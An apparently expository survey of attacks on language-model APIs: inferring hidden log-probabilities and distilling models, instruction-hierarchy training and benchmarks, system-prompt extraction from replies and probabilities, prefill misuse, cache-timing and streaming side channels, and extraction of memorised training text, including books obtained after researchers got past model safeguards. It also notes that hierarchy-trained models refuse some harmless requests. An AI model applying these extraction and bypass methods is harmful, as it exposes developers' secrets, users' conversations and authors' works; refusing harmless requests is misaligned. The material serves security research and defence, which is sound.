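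Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and its API returns the top 20 log-probabilities. The caller converts them to probabilities, which add up to 0.97, and the smallest is 0.001. The other 99,980 tokens share the remaining 0.03, and none of them can have more than 0.001, because it would then be on the list. The 0.03 must therefore be spread over at least 30 tokens, but the caller can't tell which ones. One possible distribution gives 0.001 to each of 30 hidden tokens, and another gives it to 30 different ones. The total variation distance between these two is half of 0.03 + 0.03, which is 0.03, and no two distributions consistent with the API's response are further apart. With normalised log-probabilities and a realistic vocabulary, this maximum distance equals the total probability of the hidden tokens.

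An API could instead return relative scores, such as logits with an unknown constant added. The caller then knows how likely the visible tokens are compared with one another, but not their share of the total. The hidden tokens might have no probability at all, or each might be as likely as the 20th token. Nie and colleagues proved that the largest distance is then

U = M exp(τ) / (Z + M exp(τ))

where M is the number of hidden tokens, τ is the lowest visible score and Z is the sum of the exponentials of the visible scores. The unknown constant cancels, so the example's probabilities can stand in for the exponentials. M exp(τ) is 99,980 × 0.001 = 99.98 and Z is 0.97, so U is 0.99.

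The table extends the example to a hypothetical case where the top token has a probability of 0.60, the fifth has 0.02, and the top five add up to 0.90.

| Visible scores | Ambiguity, normalised | Ambiguity, relative |
|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Top 20 | 0.03 | 0.990 |
| Top 5 | 0.10 | 0.9996 |
| Top 1 | 0.40 | 0.99999 |
| None (text only) | One random token per request | One random token per request |

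The relative figures describe an unlikely worst case, in which tens of thousands of hidden tokens are all as likely as the last visible one. Nie and colleagues computed both measures for a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, after training it on maths problems. At K = 20, the relative ambiguity averaged 0.908 and the hidden tail mass only 0.176. At K = 100, the relative ambiguity was still 0.809. Their abstract presents the relative case, but the tail mass is the right measure for an API that returns true log-probabilities.

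A caller with other knowledge can sometimes narrow the set further. If the hidden model is a fine-tuned version of a known open model, the open model's scores limit what the hidden scores can be. Under the assumption that fine-tuning raised no hidden token's logit by more than 1, the relative ambiguity at K = 20 fell from 0.908 to 0.492. But the assumption was wrong for this model, and at 21% of positions fine-tuning raised at least one hidden token's logit by more than 5.

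Knowing the last layer would help recover the missing scores only if the list were much longer. In the earlier toy model with a hidden dimension of 2, three log-probabilities are enough to solve for the two hidden entries and the normalising constant, which then give the fourth score. *The Gradient That Top-k Distillation Never Computes* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) reports the same threshold for seven open models, where the visible scores determined the full distribution only when their number exceeded the hidden dimension. A model with a hidden dimension of 4,096 would therefore require at least 4,097 scores. Sending more prompts doesn't help, because each prompt has its own unknown hidden vector.

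Logit bias can still undo the restriction where an API allows it. At K = 1, Nazir and colleagues combine the binary search described earlier with the top token's log-probability to get a chosen token's own log-probability. In the "yes", "no" and "maybe" example, "maybe" draws level at a bias of 2, so its log-probability is −0.41 − 2 = −2.41. (Their text adds the bias, which gives the wrong sign here.)

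### Closeness to the scores and copied skill

Nie and colleagues also tested how useful the scores are for training a copy. Their teacher was the Qwen3-0.6B model above, which they had trained on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, raising its accuracy from 4.0% to 44.6%. Each student started from the same base model, and the researchers measured how much of the teacher's 40.6-point gain it acquired. For students trained on Wikipedia text, they also measured how much closer the student's token probabilities came to the teacher's than those of a student with no teacher.

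| What the student learned from | Distance to teacher closed | Accuracy | Share of gain copied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia text, no teacher | 0% | 7.4% | 8.4% |
| Top-K scores on Wikipedia text | −14% | 15.3% | 27.8% |
| Full scores on Wikipedia text | 96.9% | 10.2% | 15.3% |
| Top-K scores on maths questions | – | 8.8% | 11.8% |
| Full scores on maths questions | – | 26.9% | 56.5% |
| 2,000 worked answers, text only | – | 43.0% | 96.1% |

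On Wikipedia text, training on full scores brought the student's probabilities very close to the teacher's but transferred little of the teacher's mathematical skill. A student trained on only the top-K scores copied more of that skill, even though its probabilities ended up further from the teacher's than those of a student trained without a teacher. Nie and colleagues suggest that it learned the teacher's most likely token well but distorted the rest of the distribution. They warn that closeness per token need not predict how much skill a copy acquires, so a provider can't judge its protection solely by how ambiguous a shortened list leaves the full scores.

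The 11.8% for top-K scores on maths questions doesn't show that a chat API is well protected, because these students saw scores only for the words of the questions, never for the steps of a solution. Chat APIs don't normally offer that kind of access. They return scores for the reply along with its text, so a caller who can get the top 20 scores can also get the worked answers. A student trained on both answers and scores matched the teacher, copying 102.6% of the gain.

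The results also depended on the task. On short programming problems, students trained on the top 20 scores gained 46.3% of what the teacher had gained, and students trained on full scores gained 44.4%, so shortening the list gave no measurable protection. Students trained on text alone matched the teacher's whole gain. All of these students were the same size as their teacher and shared its base model, which makes copying easier. When a 1.7-billion-parameter model taught the 0.6-billion-parameter model, training on top-K scores brought the student no closer to the teacher than training without them.

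Training methods can also discard information the API supplies. Many rescale the visible probabilities to sum to one, which in the worked example discards the known tail mass of 0.03. Khanbayov and Kurban proved that this kind of training does not constrain the student's total tail mass, and in their tests it drifted away from the teacher's. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) keeps the original probabilities and adds one category for all the hidden tokens. The student then learns the total probability of the hidden tokens, but not how to divide it among them.

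### Learning a model from full scores

Nie and colleagues contrast their limits with the proof by Golowich and colleagues that full scores are enough to copy a model's behaviour efficiently if the model has low logit rank. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025) also provide evidence for this property in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*. They built large matrices from the scores of open models, with a row for each prompt and a column for each combination of a possible continuation and a token that might follow it. Each entry was that token's logit after the prompt and continuation. Low-rank matrices approximated these well, and the quality of the approximation stayed consistent as the matrices grew. The narrow last layer doesn't explain this, because it restricts only the scores at a single position.

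If the rank is exactly d, the scores for d well-chosen prompts determine how the model continues every other prompt. The learning algorithm uses this as follows:

1. It samples texts from the model, selects a set of basis prompts for each position, and records their scores on some test continuations.
2. To generate text, it expresses the text so far as a weighted combination of basis prompts. It combines their next-token scores with the same weights and draws a token.
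3. It compares its predictions with the model's real scores on new continuations. If they disagree, it adds a continuation that exposed the error to the test set and starts again.

Each disagreement reveals a new direction in a d-dimensional space, so the algorithm needs only about d corrections per position. A simplified version of the algorithm, run on a tiny model trained on children's stories, produced readable sentences.

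Real APIs don't meet the proof's assumptions. The algorithm needs a score for every token in the vocabulary, but these APIs return at most 20 scores. It must also be able to submit any sequence of tokens, including one that ends partway through a reply, and see what comes next. A chat API without prefill doesn't allow this, because the template always starts a new assistant turn.

The number of queries is another obstacle. The proof's upper bound on queries grows with the 13th power of the text's length, so for a text of 100 tokens this factor alone is 10²⁶. The algorithm might need far fewer queries in practice, but nobody has shown that it would work on a large model. Real models also fit the low-rank assumption less well than the proof requires. On OLMo2-1b, a small open model, doubling the rank reduced the approximation error by about 7%, while the proof requires a roughly 700-fold reduction.

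An algorithm that sees only sampled text may be unable to learn a low-rank model efficiently. Even rank-2 models can encode problems that researchers believe no efficient algorithm can learn from random samples. Golowich and colleagues leave open whether a caller who chooses the prompts but sees only sampled tokens could learn such a model efficiently.

### Estimating probabilities from text alone

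If a caller estimates a token's probability p by counting how often it comes next in n samples, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a token's true probability is 0.1, a caller needs 0.1 × 0.9 / 0.01², or 900, samples to estimate it with a standard error of 0.01. About two-thirds of such estimates would fall within 0.01 of the true value. For 95% of them to be that close, the caller would need about 3,500 samples.

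Estimating the probability of a rare token takes far more draws. A token with a probability of one in a million has a 37% chance of never appearing in a million draws, and estimating its probability to within 10% would take about 100 million. If a token never appears in 1,000 draws, the caller can say with 95% confidence only that its probability is below about 0.3%, not that it is zero.

Rough estimates of token probabilities are enough for some purposes. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), which tests whether one model derives from another, estimated OLMo-7B's token probabilities from text the model generated. The correlation with the true values was 0.71 with one sample per prompt, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16. The individual estimates were crude, but the test combines a great many of them.

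Sampling can also recover the normalisation that relative scores leave out. In the worked example, about 30 of 1,000 sampled tokens would fall outside the visible 20, giving an estimated tail mass of 0.03 with a standard error of about 0.005. This estimate brings the ambiguity most of the way down from 0.99 to 0.03. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), on protecting exercises against AI cheating, likewise uses the frequency of returned answers when an API's reported probabilities are rescaled or unusable.

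These calculations require a temperature of 1, with no top-k or top-p truncation and no logit bias. The draws must be independent, so the caller can't reuse a fixed seed or receive a cached reply. The prompt and model version must stay the same. With a reasoning model, each visible answer follows different hidden reasoning, so the counts give an average over many sequences rather than the probabilities at one position.

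A high temperature makes rare tokens easier to find, and a caller who knows the temperature can correct for it. A token one-millionth as likely as the top token at T = 1 is one-thousandth as likely at T = 2, the highest value OpenAI allows. The caller then squares the observed ratio to get the ratio at T = 1. Golowich and colleagues show that a sufficiently high temperature would make sampling an efficient substitute for scores in their algorithm, but this could require values far above 2.

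Callers can't correct for truncation in the same way. In the three-token example, if top-k sampling uses k = 2, "maybe" never appears, however many requests the caller sends. If the provider fixes such a limit and offers neither log-probabilities nor logit bias, the caller can't recover the excluded tokens' probabilities after that prompt.

A caller who can sample without truncation can still estimate the probabilities that a shorter list of scores leaves out, but needs more draws to do so. In the worked example, a caller with K = 1 would need about 4,900 draws to estimate the fifth token's probability of 0.02 to within 10%. The number of draws needed still protects the model's last layer. The earlier example of parameter recovery needed 102 million logits, many of them for very rare tokens, and estimating the probability of a one-in-a-million token to the same precision takes about 100 million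 draws. The model's skills are much less protected, since the student model in Nie and colleagues' study copied almost all of its teacher's gain using 2,000 ordinary answers.

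## System messages, roles and caller-written history

A model's token scores depend on the whole prompt, including any part the caller can't see. The scores that reveal a model's last layer can therefore also reveal a developer's hidden instructions, and so can ordinary answers. Developers often rely on the model to keep those instructions private and to follow them when an end user objects. How far they can rely on it depends on how the model treats roles.

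### How a model learns to rank instructions

The special tokens that mark roles in a chat template don't enforce permissions, so a model has to learn from examples which role's instructions should take priority. An operating system, by contrast, checks a program's permissions before letting it open a protected file, and nothing written inside the program can change the outcome.

In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to rank the system message above the user's messages, and both above text returned by tools, such as web pages. The model should still follow lower-ranked instructions that are consistent with higher-ranked ones. For example, if the system message tells the model to act as a car salesman, the model should accept a user's request to speak Spanish but not an order to sell a car for $1.

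The team made different training examples for compatible and conflicting instructions. For compatible instructions, it split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into parts and put them in messages of different rank. The model learned to give the answer it would have given to the whole request. For conflicting instructions, the model learned to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranked one, or to refuse if that left nothing sensible to do. The examples also taught it to refuse requests for the system message while still answering harmless questions about the message, such as whether the model had a browser.

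Wallace and colleagues compared this model with one that had similar fine-tuning but no ranking examples. Resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, with the largest gain on attempts to extract the system message. It rose by up to 34% on kinds of attack left out of training, including attempts to obtain a password. Explaining the ranking in a system message, without the training, worked much less well. The trained model was less likely to accept some harmless requests that resembled attacks, and the team still expected powerful attacks to succeed.

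OpenAI has since split the top rank in two. Its own system message comes first, followed by the developer's instructions, the user's messages and tool output. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible responses, and let Cᵢ be the responses that satisfy the instructions of role i, counting from the highest rank. Then

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one response belongs to both sets, and Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ otherwise.

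Suppose OpenAI's message bans the word "pixel", the developer asks for JSON (a structured text format), and the user wants a definition that contains "pixel". B₁ contains every response without the word, and B₂ contains those that are in JSON. No response in B₂ satisfies the user, so B₃ equals B₂. If the user had also asked for French, the formula would discard that request too, because it treats a role's instructions as one set. In the paper's explanation, the model ignores the conflicting instructions, which is the more sensible reading.

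Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini to follow this ranking by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Each task had a high-ranking instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a short program that checked the reply. A second model wrote a message that conflicted with the instruction, tested it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revised it. Some tasks only looked like attacks, and refusing those counted as a failure.

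The average score over 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. The score rose from 83% to 95% when developer and user instructions conflicted, but stayed at 86% when system and developer instructions conflicted. The team also paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bounty for success. These testers got the original model to break its instructions on 36.2% of tasks and the trained model on 11.7%. Only about 0.4% of attempts against the trained model succeeded, but the testers averaged 52 attempts per task. The rate per task matters more when the instructions protect a secret, because a single leak is enough to expose it.

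### How well recent models keep the ranking

In *IH-Benchmark* (2026), McCauley, Kan and Martin of the security company HiddenLayer tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between instructions, running each test five times. In some tests the user contradicted the system message, and in others content returned by a tool contradicted the user. The table shows how often five of the models followed the higher-ranked instruction. The last column covers only system-message rules about what the model may disclose.

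| Model | System over user | User over tool content | Disclosure rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 (medium reasoning) | 98.3% | 97.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 100.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 (R) | 92.7% | 61.2% | 68.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 71.1% | 33.7% | 70.7% |
| Qwen 3 235B-A22B | 60.4% | 5.4% | 56.0% |
| Average of all 32 | 84.6% | 69.6% | 82.0% |

The models averaged 96.6% and 98.3% when nothing conflicted, so most of the failures came from the conflicts themselves. Developers can't assume that a model that obeys the system message in one kind of conflict will obey it in another. Grok 4.20 nearly matched Claude Opus 4.6 when a user's message conflicted with the system message, but did far worse when content from a tool did. Across all models, content from tools changed the format or language of the answer about half the time, but caused a forbidden disclosure only about a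 fifth of the time.

Some of the tool tests depended on caller-written history. The team wrote a tool call and its result into the conversation as if the model had made the call, so every model received the same content. Researchers can run such controlled comparisons only because the API lets callers write the model's earlier turns.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would resist a determined person. McCauley and colleagues used fixed templates with one user message each and didn't revise attacks that failed. OpenAI and Anthropic have since replaced the two best models in the table, so their current models may do better.

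### Extracting a prompt from text

Before providers trained models on this ranking, a caller could often get a hidden prompt by asking for it. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, measured this on 11 models, using prompts they already knew. The prompts came from a set of machine-written instructions, from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, and from a public list of 153 role descriptions similar to real system messages. For each prompt, they sent up to 105 variations of a request to repeat the conversation. On GPT-4 they sent only the 15 most effective variations, which cost less than $1 per prompt.

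They measured success in two ways. An exact match required every sentence of the prompt to appear in the guess, though the guess could contain other text as well. An approximate match required at least 90% of the prompt's tokens to appear in the right order, so a guess with 92 tokens of a 100-token prompt would count. The second measure tolerates trivial differences, such as a changed capital letter. Averaged over the three sources, these were the results for four of the models:

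| Model | Exact match | Approximate match |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 63.3% | 86.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.7% | 87.5% |
| Llama-2-chat-70B | 59.6% | 95.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | 48.7% | 67.9% |

A model can also invent a plausible prompt, and an outsider has no original to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues therefore checked whether different requests returned the same text, since a model is unlikely to invent the same prompt repeatedly. To judge this agreement, they trained a small classifier on 16,000 attempts. For most of the models they tested, over 90% of the guesses the classifier rated as reliable were correct.

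Knowing the prompt also helps a caller find out which model a product uses. The caller gives the recovered prompt to several candidate models and compares their answers with the product's. With six candidates, this method identified the right model in 71.7% of 60 test cases.

The models in the main experiment had no instruction to keep their prompts secret. Bing Chat, Microsoft's assistant at the time, had one, but the team still obtained what appeared to be its prompt. The system message they extracted from Claude 3 Sonnet was very similar to a published version, but it lacked three sentences and had one extra. Several extractions agreed with each other, so Anthropic may have changed the message after that version was published.

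Zhang and colleagues then tested a filter that blocked any reply containing five consecutive words from the prompt. It stopped every basic extraction from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but they could get around it by asking for the text in an altered form and converting it back. In this test, the filter was less effective on models that followed instructions better. They recovered an average of 72% of the prompts from Llama-2-chat-70B, 35% from a 33-billion-parameter model, and almost none from Alpaca-7B, which was not capable enough to follow the request.

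These rates are out of date, since providers now train models to refuse such requests. But a caller may not need to ask for the prompt. Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024), in *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, trained a model to reconstruct prompts from answers to normal questions, which a filter for suspicious requests would not catch.

How much such a method can recover depends partly on how many answers the attacker sees. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) distinguishes an attacker who sees one answer to someone else's prompt from an end user who can question a model many times under the same system message. The end user gets much more information, because each question can reveal a different part of the instructions.

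Different prompts can also produce the same answer. *PTP* (2026) trains a model to read an answer backwards and predict the prompt from its last token to its first. It accepts any prompt that would make the original model produce the observed answer. An equivalent prompt may be just as useful as the original to someone copying a product, but it would be little help in finding a password in the original prompt that never affected the answer.

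### Extracting a prompt from log-probabilities

Token scores contain information about the hidden prompt that may never appear in a reply. Suppose the user's message is "Hello". If the hidden prompt is about cooking, the model might give "recipe" a probability of one in 10,000 as the next word, compared with one in a million if the prompt is about law. The reply will almost certainly begin with a greeting either way, but the probability of "recipe" differs by a factor of 100. Many other tokens will also have small differences in their scores.

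In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) tested how long a one-word change affects a model's later predictions. They replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the model's token probabilities at later points in the original and changed versions. The probabilities of the most likely tokens soon became almost the same again, but small differences remained among the unlikely ones.

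They then trained a second model, with 222 million parameters, to reconstruct prompts from next-token probabilities. Its input was all 32,000 probabilities from Llama-2 7B, split into 42 pieces that it read much like words. They used 2.33 million prompts, keeping 1% for testing, and the method handled at most 64 tokens.

The table shows results for the chat version of Llama-2 7B. Token overlap is an F1 score, which combines the share of the prompt's tokens that the method found with the share of its guessed tokens that were correct.

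| What the method used | Exact recovery | Token overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Best of 20 text requests for the prompt | 0% | 32.9 |
| A trained model reading an ordinary reply | 0% | 65.1 |
| A trained model reading all probabilities | 23.4% | 75.8 |

Exact recovery fell to 8.2% on a separate set of coding prompts and to 6.6% on human-written chat prompts. The method thus depended heavily on the hidden prompt resembling its training data.

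Text requests scored 0% for Morris and colleagues, who had told the model not to reveal its prompt, while Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had earlier recovered 44.6% of prompts exactly from the same chat model. The gap doesn't show how much the secrecy instruction helped, because the two teams also used different prompts and different tests. Morris and colleagues used a stricter measure, which replies with any extra words probably failed, and the earlier team could choose the best of 105 replies.

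Nazir and colleagues, whose method reads probabilities over several steps of a reply, also found that using more steps improves recovery. Recovery rose by 5 to 27 percentage points when they trained their model on 16 steps and gave it 32 at test time. Later parts of a reply presumably depend on parts of the prompt that barely affect its first word.

Restrictions on scores do limit this route. Recovering a full list of probabilities from Llama-2 would take about 320,000 requests at ten per token, the rate given earlier for the simplest binary search. A caller who knew the last layer would need only about 41,000 requests, since they could compute the remaining scores from about 4,096 of them. If a model returns no log-probabilities and accepts no logit bias, the caller can't recover scores this way and has only the text to work with.

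### What a system message should leave out

Telling a model to keep its prompt secret makes it less likely to reveal the prompt. In McCauley and colleagues' tests, adding clauses that told the model to ignore attempts to override a rule raised average compliance from 78.3% to 93.2%. But the secrecy instruction is still part of the same sequence as the other instructions, and the model follows it only as reliably as its training allows. A caller can keep trying to extract the prompt, and the developer may never notice.

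The instruction also doesn't stop the prompt from affecting other answers, and users can infer parts of the prompt from those effects. If a system message tells a shopping assistant to recommend the store's own brand first, a customer can work this out from a few recommendations.

Wallace and colleagues note that system messages sometimes contain passwords and other private information. Developers should leave these out, along with access keys and other customers' personal data. If an assistant needs to look up an order, the model can produce a request with the order number, and the developer's server can add the access key and check that the order belongs to this customer. The model never has the key, so its replies can't reveal it.

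Limits that must hold should also be enforced on the server. A system message might allow discounts of up to 20%, but the server should reject a larger one even if the model's output includes it. Customers may still discover the limit and ask for the full 20%. The wording, tone and working methods in a system message can't be moved to the server, because they have to be in the model's input to work. A developer should assume that a persistent competitor will eventually recover something close to them.

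### Prefill and why Anthropic removed it

With prefill, the caller writes the beginning of the assistant's reply and the model continues from there. The probability of a complete answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 given token 1) × P(token 3 given tokens 1 and 2) × …

With prefill, the caller writes the first tokens of the reply and the model generates the rest. Suppose a developer wants a JSON object, which begins with a brace, but the model starts with a brace only 70% of the time and with a polite sentence otherwise. If the developer supplies the brace, every reply starts correctly, and the model is likely to continue with JSON because that is what usually follows a brace.

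Developers have used this widely. In *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, a post on the forum of the data company Databricks, cormierjohn lists three uses: forcing an output format, resuming an interrupted answer and continuing some tasks that involve tools. Resuming also saves money, because the model doesn't have to write the first part again.

Prefill also gives the caller more influence than an instruction would. Wallace and colleagues rank the model's own outputs below the user's messages. That ranking helps a model decide whether to follow a request, but a prefilled opening contains no request. It is already part of the answer, and models strongly tend to continue a text consistently. Callers can misuse prefill to get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give.

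Anthropic stopped accepting prefill in February 2026, starting with Claude Opus 4.6. The post on the Databricks forum describes the effect on one developer, who was using Claude Opus 4.7 through Databricks. Each request that ended with an assistant message failed, with an error stating that the model did not support prefill and that the conversation must end with a user message. A Databricks employee replied that the company's own proxy caused the error, and suggested sending such requests directly to Anthropic. That advice was probably wrong for this model, since Anthropic had dropped prefill one version earlier and the error message refers to the model.

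To control the output format, developers can use structured outputs instead. The developer supplies a schema, and the server typically allows only tokens that fit it. This is more reliable than an opening brace, which doesn't stop the model from making a mistake later. Anthropic also offers strict tool use, which does the same for the data a model sends to a tool.

The other uses of prefill have weaker substitutes. The Databricks employee suggested putting the partial answer in the last user message and asking the model to continue from there. The model may still repeat or rephrase some of it, because the text is now part of a request. Stop sequences, which end the reply at a chosen string, can cut off unwanted text after the answer. The developer who reported the error had deleted the trailing assistant messages, which avoided the error but silently changed the results of any program that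 relied on prefill.

Anthropic has since removed another way to control how a reply begins. Claude Fable 5.1 rejects requests that force a tool call, leaving the model to choose whether to make one. Callers can still write earlier assistant turns, subject to the check on edited history described in a later section. Anthropic has also given developers more control through the system role. A beta feature from September 2026 lets a system message within the conversation apply only to the current turn, which suits short, temporary reminders.

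### Leaks through timing and packet sizes

Prompts can also leak to people who never read a reply. Zhou and colleagues describe how another customer of the same provider can do this by measuring response times, and how someone on the network can do it by watching encrypted traffic. Either can learn something about an end user's private messages as well as a developer's instructions.

The first leak comes from prompt caching, which makes a reply start sooner if the server has recently processed a prompt with the same opening. If all customers share one cache, a caller can send a guess at someone else's prompt and measure the delay. A fast response suggests that another customer recently sent the same text.

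In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether commercial providers share prompt caches between users. They compared response times for prompts that another account had just sent with times for new prompts, and used a statistical test to separate real differences from network noise. They found caches shared across all users at seven providers, including OpenAI.

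The timing also suggested the architecture of one of OpenAI's embedding models, which OpenAI had not published. The model responded faster when the beginning of a text matched an earlier one, even if the rest differed. A server can reuse work this way if each token draws only on the tokens before it, so the team concluded that the model was probably a decoder-only transformer, the type used for chat.

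An attacker can use a cache only to check whether a guess is right, and the guess must match the cached prompt from the first token. The attacker has no realistic chance of guessing an unknown letter of several pages, but can much more easily check whether someone uses a known template, or which of a few names appears in it. Providers can prevent this by keeping a separate cache for each customer, and several changed their caching after the team reported the problem. With separate caches, customers lose only the savings from reusing work done on other customers' prompts, and most of the benefit comes from their own repeated prompts.

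When an API streams an answer, it sends the text in small pieces as the model produces them, and the packet sizes leak information. Encryption hides the content of each piece but not its approximate length. If a server sends "The", " answer" and " is" separately, an observer can see that the second piece is four characters longer than each of the others. Over a whole answer, the packet sizes and the time between packets form a pattern.

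Microsoft researchers McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that such patterns can reveal a conversation's topic. They trained classifiers to distinguish questions about one sensitive subject, the legality of money laundering, from unrelated traffic. For many of the 28 models they tested, the classifiers separated the two almost perfectly.

Such an observer would usually be searching for a rare topic, so even a low false-alarm rate could produce far more false alarms than real cases. The researchers therefore also estimated performance with 10,000 unrelated conversations for each relevant one. For many models, the classifier could find 5% to 20% of the relevant conversations without a false alarm. An internet provider or government searching a million conversations, about 100 of them on the topic, could thus identify 5 to 20 of those 100. The researchers estimated the false-alarm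 rate from a much smaller sample, so a real search of that size might still produce some false alarms.

The researchers tested three defences: adding random padding to each piece, sending several tokens together, and inserting extra packets. Each made the classifiers less accurate, but none stopped them completely. OpenAI and Microsoft now add random text of varying length to streamed responses, and Mistral has added a similar measure. Padding uses some bandwidth, and grouping tokens makes the answer appear less smoothly. A developer whose users discuss sensitive subjects can also turn streaming off. An observer then sees little more than the total length of the answer and the time it took, but the user has to wait for the whole reply.

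## Recovering training text through a chat interface

Besides leaking text from someone's current conversation or product, replies can expose text from the model's training data, such as a stranger's e-mail signature or most of a novel. A model has memorised a passage if it can reproduce the passage word for word or nearly so. Larger models memorise more, and passages that appear many times in the training data are easier to recover.

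### Why chat training hides memorised text

The usual test for memorisation is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a passage from its training data and check whether it generates the next 50. This suits a base model, which is trained only to continue documents. A chat model receives the 50 tokens as a user's message, so it tends to reply to the passage instead of continuing it. Providers also train chat models to decline some requests for copied text.

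*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) compared how often two OpenAI models reproduced web text. They collected 50 million tokens from the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo by asking it to continue random snippets. Of these tokens, 0.02% belonged to 50-token runs that also appeared in a large collection of web text. For gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which isn't a conversational model, the share was 0.85%.

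The team then found a kind of prompt that made the chat model drop its assistant style and produce text resembling web pages, some of it copied from the training data. With $200 of queries, they recovered over 10,000 different passages, the longest of which was more than 4,000 characters. They checked 15,000 outputs for personal information, such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and found memorised examples in 16.9%.

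The team took the 1,000 longest of these passages and gave each model all but the last 50 tokens of each one. The chat model completed 3.5% of the passages exactly, and the instruct model completed 75%. The chat model had already produced every one of them, so this usual test missed over 90% of the text the model was known to have memorised.

OpenAI had not published its training data, so Nasr and colleagues searched for the outputs in nine terabytes of text from four public datasets. They counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens. Apart from direct quotations, news articles written after the datasets were compiled never matched them for more than 25 tokens in a row, so a 50-token match was very unlikely to be a coincidence. The method probably undercounted memorized text, because when the team searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, compared with 70 in the datasets.

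The researchers told OpenAI in August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing, and OpenAI worked with them to reduce the problem. The technique did not work on any other company's production model they tried. Blocking a particular kind of prompt doesn't remove the memorised text from a model's weights.

### Books from four production models

For *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues ran tests in August and September 2025 on newer models: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3. They tried to recover thirteen books, eleven of them still in copyright in the US. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, was already known to have memorised most of these books, so they aren't a typical sample.

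Researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 a sentence or two from the start of a book, then asked for the rest in stages without supplying any more of the original. Gemini and Grok complied, but Claude and GPT-4.1 did so only after the researchers bypassed their safeguards.

Ahmed and colleagues measured success by counting only near-verbatim blocks of at least 100 words that appeared in the same order as in the book. The table shows their results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers the requests to continue.

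| Model | Share of book recovered | Longest block | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced over 94% of *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Most other combinations of model and book produced 10% of the text or less, and the team could not recover one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, from any model. As a control, the team used a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training data ended, and none of the four models could continue it.

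The team chose different settings for each model, so the table doesn't rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1's 4.0% is about 3,200 words, all from the first chapter, after which the model refused to continue. The team recovered more when it started again from the opening of each chapter, so the low figure depends more on when GPT-4.1 refuses than on how much it has memorised.

The team notified all four providers in September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. Three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four companies have since released newer models, which these results don't cover.

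The findings are relevant to copyright cases. In 2025, two US judges ruling on authors' suits against Anthropic and Meta noted that the plaintiffs had no compelling evidence that the models could output copies of their books. A German court ruled against OpenAI, finding that both the outputs and the memorised text inside a model can infringe copyright. OpenAI is appealing.

### The chance of success over many tries

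A single test of whether a passage appears can mislead, because sampling is random. Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, proposed measuring the probability of success over repeated tries. If a passage appears with probability p on each try, all of n independent tries miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

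1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each request has a 0.1% chance of returning a given training passage, 1,000 independent requests have a 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, chance of returning it at least once. A caller needs 2,995 requests for a 95% chance, and ten requests give about 1%. The formula doesn't apply to greedy decoding, where repeating a request normally returns the same answer.

The probability p that a single reply reproduces a passage is the product of the token probabilities. If a passage has 50 tokens with a probability of 0.87 each, p is 0.87⁵⁰, or about 0.00095. Doubling the length to 100 tokens squares p to about one in a million. Long texts are therefore much easier to recover in stages than in a single reply.

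Log-probabilities let an auditor calculate p without sampling. The auditor runs the whole passage through the model once, reads the log-probability of each correct token and adds them up. In the example, each is −0.139 and the total is −6.96, which converts to a probability of 0.00095. Hayes and colleagues checked this on 250 Wikipedia passages by generating 1,000 samples for each, and the two methods agreed. *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's auditing tool, which also takes target texts and can score their tokens.

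Outside auditors can rarely calculate p through a chat API, because it returns log-probabilities for the model's reply but not for text the caller supplies. With prefill, they could move through the passage one token at a time, but none of the three providers compared earlier documents both prefill and log-probabilities for the same model. If the model happens to reproduce the passage, the log-probabilities in that response are enough to calculate p. If it departs from the passage at the 30th token, the top-K list may show how likely the correct token was, but not the probabilities of the 20 that follow.

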